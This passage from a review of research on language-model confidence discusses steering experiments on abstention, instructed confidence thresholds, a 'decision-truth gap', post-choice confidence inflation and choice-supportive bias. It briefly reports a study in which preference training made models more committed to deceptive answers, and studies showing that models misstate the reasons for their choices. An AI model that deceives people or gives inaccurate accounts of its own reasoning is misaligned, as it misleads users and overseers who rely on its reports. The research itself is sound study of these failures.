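Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to argue that steering worked mainly by changing confidence. Such an analysis tries to divide an effect among the routes that might have produced it. For example, if exercise lowers blood pressure, some of the effect may come from weight loss. To estimate that part, a researcher multiplies the effect of exercise on weight by the effect of weight on blood pressure among people who exercise equally.

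In the steering experiment, the first route by which steering affected abstention was through the margin, measured as a change from the same question without steering. Each unit of steering strength raised the margin by about 0.11, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an effect of −0.55 through this route. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of it to a redistribution of confidence.

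The second route was a change in the decision rule. Kumaran and colleagues fitted two curves relating token confidence in the best answer to abstention, one without steering and one with it. The difference between the curves measured how much more or less often Gemma abstained at the same confidence. This route accounted for −0.22, or 26% of the total.

A further effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total, went through neither route. The three percentages add up to about 132%, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the non-linear relationship between log-odds and probability. The 67% is therefore not an ordinary share of the total, but the first route is clearly the larger of the two.

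A bigger problem is that the margin and the choice come from the same five probabilities. If a question has a margin of 0.12 without steering, steering can make the model abstain only by lowering that margin by at least 0.12, whether the vector represents doubt about the answer, general caution, or a bias toward the digit 5. In each case, a mediation analysis would find a strong effect through "confidence", because abstaining appears in the output probabilities as a lower margin.

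Here the margin determines the choice, whereas in the exercise example someone can lose weight without their blood pressure falling. Controlling for question difficulty, as Kumaran and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because it only guards against a third factor that affects both the margin and the choice.

The second route has the same weakness. With or without steering, Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability. Steering changed how the probability not assigned to the best answer was divided between abstaining and the other answers. If the best answer has a probability of 0.35, the model answers when abstaining has 0.30 and abstains when abstaining has 0.40. A shift between the fitted curves could therefore reflect a change in this division rather than a different confidence threshold.

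The analysis therefore describes how the output probabilities moved, but it can't show that steering worked by changing the model's estimate of being right. Showing that would require an intermediate measure that is separate from the choice itself. One candidate is the confidence the model states in a separate conversation under the same steering.

The same arithmetic could also explain why GPT-4o's token confidence predicted abstention almost by itself when the prompt contained a threshold. A higher probability of abstaining would have lowered the measured confidence even if the model's assessment of its answer stayed the same.

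### Thresholds from 0 to 100

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models directly what confidence threshold, T, to use. They instructed each model to rate the probability that its answer was correct, without writing the rating down. The model was to give its answer if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

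All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, at least with the prompts used in the final analysis. For GPT-4o, token confidence from Phase 1 and the instructed threshold affected abstention about equally. The prompts gave these models the threshold, whereas the models that ignored Wang and colleagues' penalties had to work it out themselves.

To summarize how the models combined the two inputs, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the instructed threshold at which a model with a given confidence would abstain half the time. Leaving aside the difficulty of the question, this is

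T₅₀ = scale × confidence + shift,

with everything in percentage points. The scale is the number of points by which the threshold must rise to cancel the effect of one more point of confidence. A model that follows the instruction exactly switches when its confidence equals the threshold, so T₅₀ always equals its confidence. Its scale is therefore 1 and its shift is 0. A higher scale means that confidence has more influence relative to the threshold than it should, and a lower scale means that it has less.

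The last column of the table shows how gradually the model switches to abstaining, measured as the number of points the threshold must be above T₅₀ for the model to abstain about 73% of the time. A model that strictly followed the rule would have a value close to 0.

| Model | Phase 2 abstention | Phase 4 scale | Phase 4 shift | Softness of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 |
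| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 |

When GPT-4o is 80% confident, its T₅₀ is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, so it would abstain more often than not even if told to answer whenever it was more than 50% confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such departures from the instructed threshold reflect different implicit penalties for errors and needless abstentions. But the instructed threshold is supposed to determine how those penalties are weighed, so a model that adds its own is not following the instruction.

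A scale near 1 does not guarantee that a model respects a strict threshold. DeepSeek's T₅₀ at the same confidence is about 76%, which looks close to ideal, but this figure leaves out the effect of difficulty. That amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. For a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients add about 21 points, which raises DeepSeek's T₅₀ to roughly 96%. Under a 90% rule, DeepSeek would then answer slightly more than half the time at a confidence of 80% and about a third of the time at 50%.

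The scale also depends on how the researchers measure confidence. The rescaling constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. A different constant would stretch or compress the confidence values and so change the scale, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

Gemma's result also depended on finding a suitable prompt. With the wording that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%, with an abstention rate of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so high abstention was not unique to the chosen prompt.

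Still, the researchers chose a prompt because the model abstains at a high threshold, so the finding that the threshold matters is partly a result of that choice. The choice may also explain Gemma's low scale, since a stronger response to the threshold makes confidence look weaker by comparison. The finding that confidence matters isn't a result of the choice, because the researchers didn't select for that. But confidence added little in Gemma. The threshold alone closed 34% of the gap to a perfect prediction, and adding token confidence raised this to 37%. In GPT-4o, adding token confidence raised the figure from 11% to 24%.

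A company that writes a 90% rule for its fraud agent can't assume the rule will work as worded, because a paraphrase with the same meaning may produce very different behaviour.

### Internal confidence and the written number

Verbal confidence modestly improved predictions of abstention. In Phase 2, adding it to a regression that already included token confidence and question features closed another 4% to 6% of the gap to perfect prediction. Adding token confidence to a regression with verbal confidence closed another 3% to 9%. In Phase 4, verbal confidence was the better predictor for Gemma, but it added only 0.2% for DeepSeek.

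Verbal confidence was nevertheless worse than token confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 versus 0.63 to 0.75 across the four models). It evidently reflected something that affected abstention but had little to do with correctness.

Gemma's internal activity just before its Phase 1 answer helps explain this. Kumaran and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on that activity, which accounted for 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. After they controlled for the activity, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. The activity also predicted later abstention after they controlled for both measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. The two measures therefore seem to capture only part of Gemma's internal state, and it is unknown what else in that state predicts abstention.

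These results fit a shared cause, but they don't show that the number a model writes drives its decision. The models chose whether to abstain without access to their verbal confidence. During steering, Gemma's prompt contained no stated probability and asked for a single digit, so the vector's effect on the choice didn't pass through a written number. Even in Phase 4, the prompt told the models not to write their confidence rating, although DeepSeek often wrote more than the digit and may sometimes have included a rating.

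The steering experiment confirms one prediction of a shared cause, since changing an internal state changed the model's action even though it wrote no probability. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test the other prediction, that the stated probability and the action would change together. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had changed Gemma 3's verbal confidence by swapping its internal activity after an answer, but that was a separate intervention at a different point in the text. Applying one steering vector in both situations would show whether the same state affects both the stated confidence and the action.

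When a model does write a number first, that number could still affect its decision. An experimenter could test this by letting the fraud agent write 95% and then steering it towards low confidence before it decides whether to report. If it still reported, but the same steering stopped it from reporting when it had written no number, the written 95% would be having its own effect on the decision.

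## Stated confidence as a sign of commitment rather than correctness

In the abstention study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, verbal confidence helped to predict which questions a model would skip, although it was a poor guide to which answers were right. In most tests in Kumaran's June 2026 follow-up, a model's rating of its own answer was a much better predictor of whether the model would later keep that answer than of whether the answer was right. He concludes that the rating mainly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. His results are good evidence that the rating and the decision share a cause, but weaker evidence that this cause is a readiness to commit, because a mistaken estimate of correctness could have the same effects.

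### Rating first, deciding later

The design is based on experiments in which a rodent smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. The animal then waits an unpredictable time for its reward, or gives up and starts again. Researchers use its willingness to wait as a measure of its confidence. Language models can also rate their confidence directly, so Kumaran could measure the rating and the later decision separately.

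Each model first answered a question. In a separate conversation, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on the same ten-step scale as in the earlier study. In a third conversation, it saw the question and answer and chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this choice, and the decision prompt didn't contain the rating.

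Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and a set of MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning, and rated each answer from 0 to 100. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode) took these tests plus SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoning models had access to their original reasoning when they rated an answer and when they decided what to do with it.

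### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran compares the two kinds of prediction on the same answers:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

For example, GPT-4o's 0-to-100 confidence ratings on SimpleQA predicted whether the model would keep or withhold an answer (AUROC 0.842) much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.606, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing).

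Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt wording and rating format, the average gap for verbal confidence was +0.16. Across the 23 combinations with token confidence, the average gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though on SimpleQA it was +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The 46 combinations reuse the same eight models and many of the same questions, so they are not independent tests.

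The gap doesn't seem to depend on the cautious wording that the decision prompt shared with the earlier study. Removing that wording cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap for verbal confidence was still positive in nearly every case.

In the reasoning models, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16, but its size varied a lot between models. It was largest for Qwen on SuperGPQA, at +0.27. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gaps, averaging about +0.09, and two of its four were too small to distinguish from zero. The one negative gap was for Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model gave almost every answer a similar rating.

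### Two explanations for the gap

A model's ratings can predict its decisions better than they predict correctness, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 80% and another 100 at 60%, and 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If it stands by every answer in the first group and withholds every answer in the second, the AUROC is 1 for the decision but about 0.62 for correctness.

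For correctness, the 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones form 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 80 × 40 = 3,200 pairs, and the ratings are tied in 80 × 20 + 60 × 40 = 4,000. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 5,200/8,400, or about 0.62. The gap is 0.38, even though the ratings reflect only an accurate estimate of correctness.

Kumaran therefore considers two accounts:

1. rating = truth estimate + random noise
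2. rating = truth estimate + commitment component

The commitment component in the second account is the model's tendency to stand by an answer regardless of whether it is right. In both accounts, the model withholds an answer if its rating is below a cut-off, so both can produce a gap.

### Removing the evidence from the rating

To separate the accounts, Kumaran removed the truth estimate from the rating and examined what was left. He used token confidence as a stand-in for the truth estimate because it was the best available predictor of correctness in the non-reasoning models.

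For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token confidence. The residual is the model's actual rating minus the predicted one. For example, if the line predicts a rating of 70% for answers with a token confidence of 60%, such an answer has a residual of +15 if the model rated it at 85% and −15 if it rated it at 55%.

He then tested whether the residual predicted correctness and the later decision. He argues that under the first account the residual is only noise and should predict neither, while under the second it should predict the decision but not correctness. The results fit the second account. Across the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, the residuals from the ten-step ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. The table shows the results for SimpleQA.

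| Model | Rating: decision | Rating: correctness | Residual: decision | Residual: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.731 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.796 | 0.533 | 0.768 | 0.410 |
| GPT-4o | 0.707 | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.472 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.653 | 0.557 | 0.571 | 0.424 |

In Gemma 4, the residual predicted the decision almost as well as the full rating did, but in GPT-4o it was only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o's 0-to-100 ratings left a more informative residual, with an AUROC of 0.679.

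Noise can also make the residual predict the decision, so the test is less decisive than it looks. In the first account, the model compares the noisy rating with the cut-off. Suppose the evidence puts two answers at 70%, which is also the cut-off, and noise moves their ratings to 75% and 65%. The model gives the first answer and withholds the second. The residuals of +5 and −5 then predict the decisions perfectly, even with no commitment component. Noise would leave the decision unaffected only if it arose as the model wrote the rating and influenced nothing else.

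The results do show that the residual isn't only noise of that last kind. The model gave the rating and made the decision in separate conversations, so whatever raised a rating must also have been at work when the model decided. That could be a readiness to commit or a consistent mistake about correctness. For example, a model might overestimate the chance that any answer containing a famous name is right. It would then stand by those answers, and the residual would predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness is still a kind of confidence.

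An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by raising the penalty for a wrong answer in the rating prompt. Stated confidence should fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but stay the same if it is an estimate of correctness. Wang and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because neither stated confidence nor decisions changed much with the penalty.

### Residuals that point the wrong way

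In several cases, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with higher residuals tended to be wrong more often. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence against the first account, but subtracting the predicted rating can produce it artificially. If a model gives many answers the same rating, the fitted line still predicts higher ratings for those with higher token confidence, so they get lower residuals even though they are more likely to be right.

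Gemma 4's 0-to-100 ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme example. The model wrote 100 for almost 99% of its answers. The residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to one minus the 0.795 for token confidence. The ten-step ratings must have the same problem to some extent, since many answers share a rating.

The broader finding holds despite this problem, because Kumaran also predicted correctness from all the confidence measures together, which involves no subtraction. Typically, only about 2% of the explained variation was unique to the verbal measures. The artefact also tends to lower the residual's AUROC for the decision, so the median of 0.64 is probably an underestimate.

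Kumaran also did the reverse, removing verbal confidence from token confidence. The residual predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69 and the decision with a median AUROC of 0.63. The decision therefore seems to draw on evidence about correctness missing from the rating. This would not happen if the model simply compared the rating with a cut-off, so neither account is complete. This result resembles the failures of sufficiency that Yamin and colleagues found in medical diagnosis.

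### A weak measure of evidence in reasoning models

The residual analysis is much less informative for reasoning models because token confidence is a poor measure of their evidence. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually made one option nearly certain, even when the reasoning was doubtful.

Kumaran tried to get around this by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the models were usually almost certain already. On SuperGPQA, they often hadn't settled on an answer, so he measured token confidence after the reasoning finished. He could get a token measure for only 7 of the 16 combinations. In four of those, verbal confidence was the better predictor of correctness, and for Qwen, token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56.

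The ratings kept a median of 87% of their ability to predict the decision after Kumaran removed token confidence and actual correctness from them. But token confidence was nearly random, so removing it would leave most of that ability intact whether the ratings reflect commitment or estimated correctness. Removing actual correctness does little to separate these accounts, because whether an answer was right is a crude guide to how strong the evidence for it was. In the example with ratings of 80% and 60%, the ratings would still predict every decision after this correction, even though they are perfect truth estimates. The reasoning models clearly have a decision-truth gap, but these data can't show what causes it.

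### Reading a decision from internal activity

A better measure of the evidence might come from the model's internal activity. Researchers often read such information with a linear probe, a simple formula that they train to predict something from the activity at one token in one layer. If the activity consists of the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, the probe calculates

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities fit a set of examples, then test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes of this form to predict whether answers are correct, and reports that more complicated ones did no better.

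Probes can work where token confidence fails. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a small forecasting model's answer is correct. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe also gives an estimate partway through the reasoning, before the model has settled on an answer, so a similar probe could replace token confidence in Kumaran's analysis of reasoning models.

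Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activity immediately after its answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining, and trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the decision probe reached 0.94. All the confidence measures combined predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82. The results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.64 for correctness and 0.95 for the decision.

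Gemma 4's answers formed two clusters along the direction defined by the decision probe's weights. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Kumaran describes this as a commit-readiness state, which the model's stated confidence partly expresses.

The comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 is uneven, however. The model makes the decision itself, whereas the correctness of its answer depends on facts it may not have. If it has no information about when someone received an award, no probe can detect from its activity whether the year it picked is right.

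It also isn't surprising that the activity predicts the decision so well. The instructions for the decision were the same for every question, and Gemma 4 always chose its most probable response. Its decisions could therefore differ only because of the question, the options and the answer, all of which it had already read. The activity can contain most of what will determine a decision before the model has made it.

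Kumaran compared this with the activity at the last token of the question, where the decision probe reached only 0.68. He infers that the state emerges largely after the model has answered. But the model hadn't yet read the answer options at that token, so reading them could account for some of the increase. Measuring just before the answer would show how much the answer itself adds.

The weights of the two Gemma 4 probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the same for verbal confidence and accuracy in a small Qwen model. This is expected in Gemma 4, because its decisions were only weakly related to correctness. On SimpleQA, it withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones.

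A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read Gemma 3's verbal confidence from its activity at several tokens where changing that activity didn't affect the rating. Kumaran's steering experiment in Gemma 4 is important because it showed that activity specific to verbal confidence can influence the decision to abstain.

### First-order and second-order confidence

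These results bear on an older debate about confidence in people and animals. Suppose someone must judge which of two lights is brighter. On a first-order account, the apparent difference in brightness determines both the choice and the confidence in it. On a second-order account, the person evaluates the choice separately and can use other cues, such as how easy it felt. Only a second-order process lets people recognise that they have just made a mistake, because in a first-order process the only basis for judging the choice is the signal that led to it.

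Token confidence resembles a first-order signal, since it comes from the same probabilities that select the answer. Verbal confidence looks more like a second-order signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues changed Gemma 3's activity at the token just before its answer, where the model selects the answer's first token. This didn't affect its verbal confidence, but changing its activity just after the answer did.

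There is also evidence that models can detect their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used four measures to predict whether a model would change its answer: its verbal confidence, its token probabilities, its verdict on whether the answer was right, and how reliably it answered that question over 20 attempts. Adding a probe of the model's activity after the answer raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. The model's evaluation of its answer evidently contains information that the four measures miss.

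A second-order evaluation can still assess correctness, so the fact that verbal confidence comes from a separate process doesn't show that this process concerns commitment.

### Steering the rating and the action together

If the rating and the decision share a cause, changing that cause should change both. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this in three reasoning models. Such models often reach an answer, write "Wait" or "Hmm", and check it again. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average.

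Cheng and colleagues paused the models' reasoning after a proposed answer and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They built a steering vector from the difference in activity between high and low ratings. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence lowered the rating by 3.5 points and raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" by 36 percentage points. Steering towards high confidence raised the rating by 1.2 points and lowered the probability of such a word by 22 percentage points. The other two models responded similarly.

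We would expect this from a shared cause, although the test wasn't perfect. Cheng and colleagues chose the best vector and layer separately for each effect, so they didn't always apply the same change. Rechecking an answer is also different from withholding it from a user.

They built a second vector from the difference between the model's final proposals, after which it stopped, and its earlier ones. This vector changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the first did, but in Olmo it moved the rating by only about half a point in either direction. If the rating reflected only readiness to commit, it should have moved much more. This counts against the strongest version of Kumaran's interpretation, unless the second vector mostly captured something else about final proposals, such as how much reasoning came before them.

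A model's stated confidence in an answer can also differ from its stated willingness to defend it when researchers ask about each separately. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that training models on preferences between responses made them more committed to deceptive answers but hardly changed their reported belief in those answers. In 78% of comparisons, readers said they would be more likely to follow the response with the higher reported commitment.

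### What the order of events rules out

Kumaran doesn't claim that the rating causes the decision, and his design rules this out because the model couldn't see its rating when it decided whether to answer. The model also gave the rating before making that decision, so it can't have given a low rating to justify withholding the answer.

However, the model had already chosen its answer and could see it when it gave the rating, so it could have fitted the rating to that choice. For example, it might have rated the answer more highly because the prompt described it as the model's own. The decision prompt described the answer in the same way, so the same effect could also have made the model more willing to stand by the answer later.

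## Confidence that rises after a choice has been made

A model that rates its own answer highly may do so partly because the answer is its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models answer each question twice, with the first answer either visible or hidden the second time. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new evidence. The model also changed its answer less often, in 13.1% of cases instead of 32.5%. This is the most direct evidence of post-hoc inflation, a rise in stated probability that comes from having already chosen. But the study measured token confidence, not a number the model wrote.

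### An answer, some advice and a second answer

The main experiment used 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model first chose between the two options. A second prompt repeated the question, added advice from a fictional second model, and asked for a final answer. The researchers chose the fictional model's answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The second prompt also either showed the model's first answer or left it blank.

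The model can't remember its first answer, so the hidden condition shows how it would judge the question if it had never chosen. This design would not work with people, who would remember theirs.

Kumaran and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in its first choice, even if it later switched. The two conditions with blank advice give the clearest comparison. Average confidence in the first answer hardly changed when that answer was hidden, but it rose by 21 points when the answer was visible, and in that condition the model never switched.

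Other models showed the same bias. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 27B switched 17 percentage points less often when its answer was visible, and its confidence was 18 points higher. The differences for GPT-4o were 15 and 14 points. OpenAI's o1-preview switched 18.1% of the time with its answer visible and 42.6% with it hidden, but its token probabilities weren't available. A small DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice sensibly and switched more often when the advice agreed with it. All of these models are now old.

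Part of the difference in GPT-4o came from its confidence falling when its answer was hidden. With blank advice, its confidence rose by about 14 points when the answer was visible and fell by about 15 when the answer was hidden. The evidence didn't justify the fall either. The prompt stated that the model could change its answer, which may have lowered its confidence in an answer it couldn't see.

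### One question with numbers

Suppose the model chooses 25.3 degrees with 75% confidence, and another model with 70% accuracy chooses 16.8. If 25.3 is right, the other model had a 30% chance of giving this advice. If 16.8 is right, it had a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the evidence warrants in 25.3 is

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56.

If the other model had also chosen 25.3, the warranted confidence would be

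(0.75 × 0.70) / (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30) ≈ 0.88.

The table compares these figures with the confidence the model would report if its error on this question equalled Gemma 3 12B's average error in each condition. Those averages cover all levels of confidence and advice accuracy, so the last column is only an illustration.

| First answer | Advice | Warranted confidence | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
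| Hidden | None | 75% | 75% |
| Visible | None | 75% | 96% |
| Hidden | Agrees | 88% | 93% |
| Visible | Agrees | 88% | 97% |
| Hidden | Disagrees | 56% | 26% |
| Visible | Disagrees | 56% | 65% |

The model overreacts to disagreement when it can't see its first answer. When it can, the two biases partly cancel, which leaves its confidence fairly close to the right level. They didn't cancel in GPT-4o, whose confidence fell 25 points too low after contrary advice even when its first answer was visible.

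The Bayesian calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors, although in the prompt they had trained on the same data. If they tended to make the same mistakes, both agreement and disagreement should change confidence less, so shared training can't justify the overreaction.

The points at which the model switched show how strong the overreaction was. With two options, the model should change its answer only if the other model's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so advice with 70% accuracy should change only answers held with less than 70% confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched at least half the time on such advice whenever its confidence was below about 96%. The implied threshold was 92% for advice with 60% accuracy and 77% for advice with 50% accuracy, even though the model was told in the prompt that 50% is no better than a coin toss.

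Training on human feedback may have taught models to defer to others, which could explain some of this. But a model that simply deferred should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma's response to agreement was only about 1.1 times as large as the evidence warranted, compared with about 2.6 times for disagreement.

### Is it loyalty to its own answer?

One simpler explanation is that the model copies the visible answer without using the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some runs, the second prompt displayed the wrong number as Gemma's first answer. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt displayed its real answer. So it was using the question again, though it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

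Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so everything the model needed was in its context. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The most telling control changed the source of the first answer. When the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, so the bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared. If anything, a rational model should give more weight to another model's answer, which might add something new, than to its own earlier answer, which came from knowledge it still has. This control measured only switching, but the result fits the earlier finding that models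 are more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user.

The bias also appeared outside the latitude questions, on harder factual questions with four options, where seeing its first answer raised Gemma's log-odds of confidence by about 1.4, enough to move 50% to 80%. A formula fitted to those questions also closely predicted its confidence on school mathematics problems.

The main weakness is that confidence is measured from token probabilities. As in the steering experiment, the choice comes from the same probabilities, so the rise in confidence and the fall in switching are nearly the same result. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would produce both, even if the model's estimate that the answer is right had not risen. An experimenter could separate that tendency from a higher estimate by asking for a written probability with the first answer visible and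 again with it hidden. Kumaran's later study of commitment collected verbal confidence, but always with the answer visible.

### Choice-supportive bias in people and models

The pattern resembles choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was and the one they rejected as worse. The bias can leave them more confident than they were when they decided. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched moving dots, judged their general direction, and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were skewed towards the first judgment. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping track of the alternatives and keeps later plans consistent.

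The bias may also affect how models explain themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions and then explain their answers. People who read the explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.6), while the models' token confidence separated them fairly well (0.75 to 0.78). The researchers conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates the explanation that makes that answer look most likely, so the explanation sounds assertive even when the model's confidence is low.

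Steyvers and colleagues also offer a rival explanation. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to sound convincing. The study didn't test either idea. If committing to an answer is the cause, a model should express more doubt when it explains before answering, and a model without preference training should still sound assertive after answering. If preference training is the cause, it should matter little whether the explanation or the answer comes first.

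An assertive tone is weak evidence of confidence. When prompted to say it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, GPT-3.5 wrote all three kinds of explanation for the same answer.

### Training the bias away

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove choice-supportive bias by training four models on 2,500 generated examples. Most of the examples trained the models to evaluate a feature regardless of whether it belonged to a chosen or a rejected option. The rest trained them to rely on the facts in the prompt.

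In one test, a model chose among five options with ten features each and then had to say from memory which features belonged to which option. GPT-4o mini's score for positive features was 32 percentage points higher for chosen options than for rejected ones before training, and 7 points lower after training. In the other test, a model described neutral features of the options, and GPT-4o scored the descriptions from −5 to +5 for favouritism. Before training, GPT-4o mini's descriptions averaged 1.76 for chosen options and −2.54 for rejected ones. After training, the averages were 0.13 and −0.10.

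Across the four models, the bias fell by an average of 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in the evaluation test. The 81.5% drop is less impressive than it sounds because three of the models started with fairly small memory gaps. The evaluation test also closely resembled the training examples.

Reducing one form of the bias doesn't necessarily reduce another. When Zhuang and colleagues trained with only the examples about chosen and rejected options, the evaluation bias fell by 88% but the memory bias grew by about 20%. They didn't measure stated probabilities, so it is unclear whether their training would prevent confidence from rising after a choice.

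### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model that justifies a choice afterwards may also give the wrong reason for it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and then name the attribute that mattered most. The options might be two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models, each with and without extended reasoning.

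To infer what actually mattered, they fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Each d is the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute, and each β is the weight that the model seems to give that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 to the choice and safety contributes 2. Safety is the main driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

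On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. That match rate somewhat understates how well the models explain their choices, because when the formula predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option that the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match it. Among correctly predicted choices, the match rate could be as high as 76%. But often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option, so a model could match fairly often by guessing.

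In many mismatches, the top two attributes contributed about equally. When Freedman and Toni based the driver on the model's actual choice, they found a mismatch rate of 42% in such cases and 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

They also removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 mismatches. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36%. The named attribute therefore usually mattered less than the inferred one, though it wasn't necessarily irrelevant.

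These errors may come from the models' limited access to how they weigh the attributes, rather than from justifying a choice after the fact. Freedman and Toni also had the models score how decisive each attribute was in a fresh context, without making a choice. The attribute with the highest score matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, almost the same rate as before.

### Asking for a reason can change the choice

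Requesting an explanation can also affect the decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The models had to give their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation.

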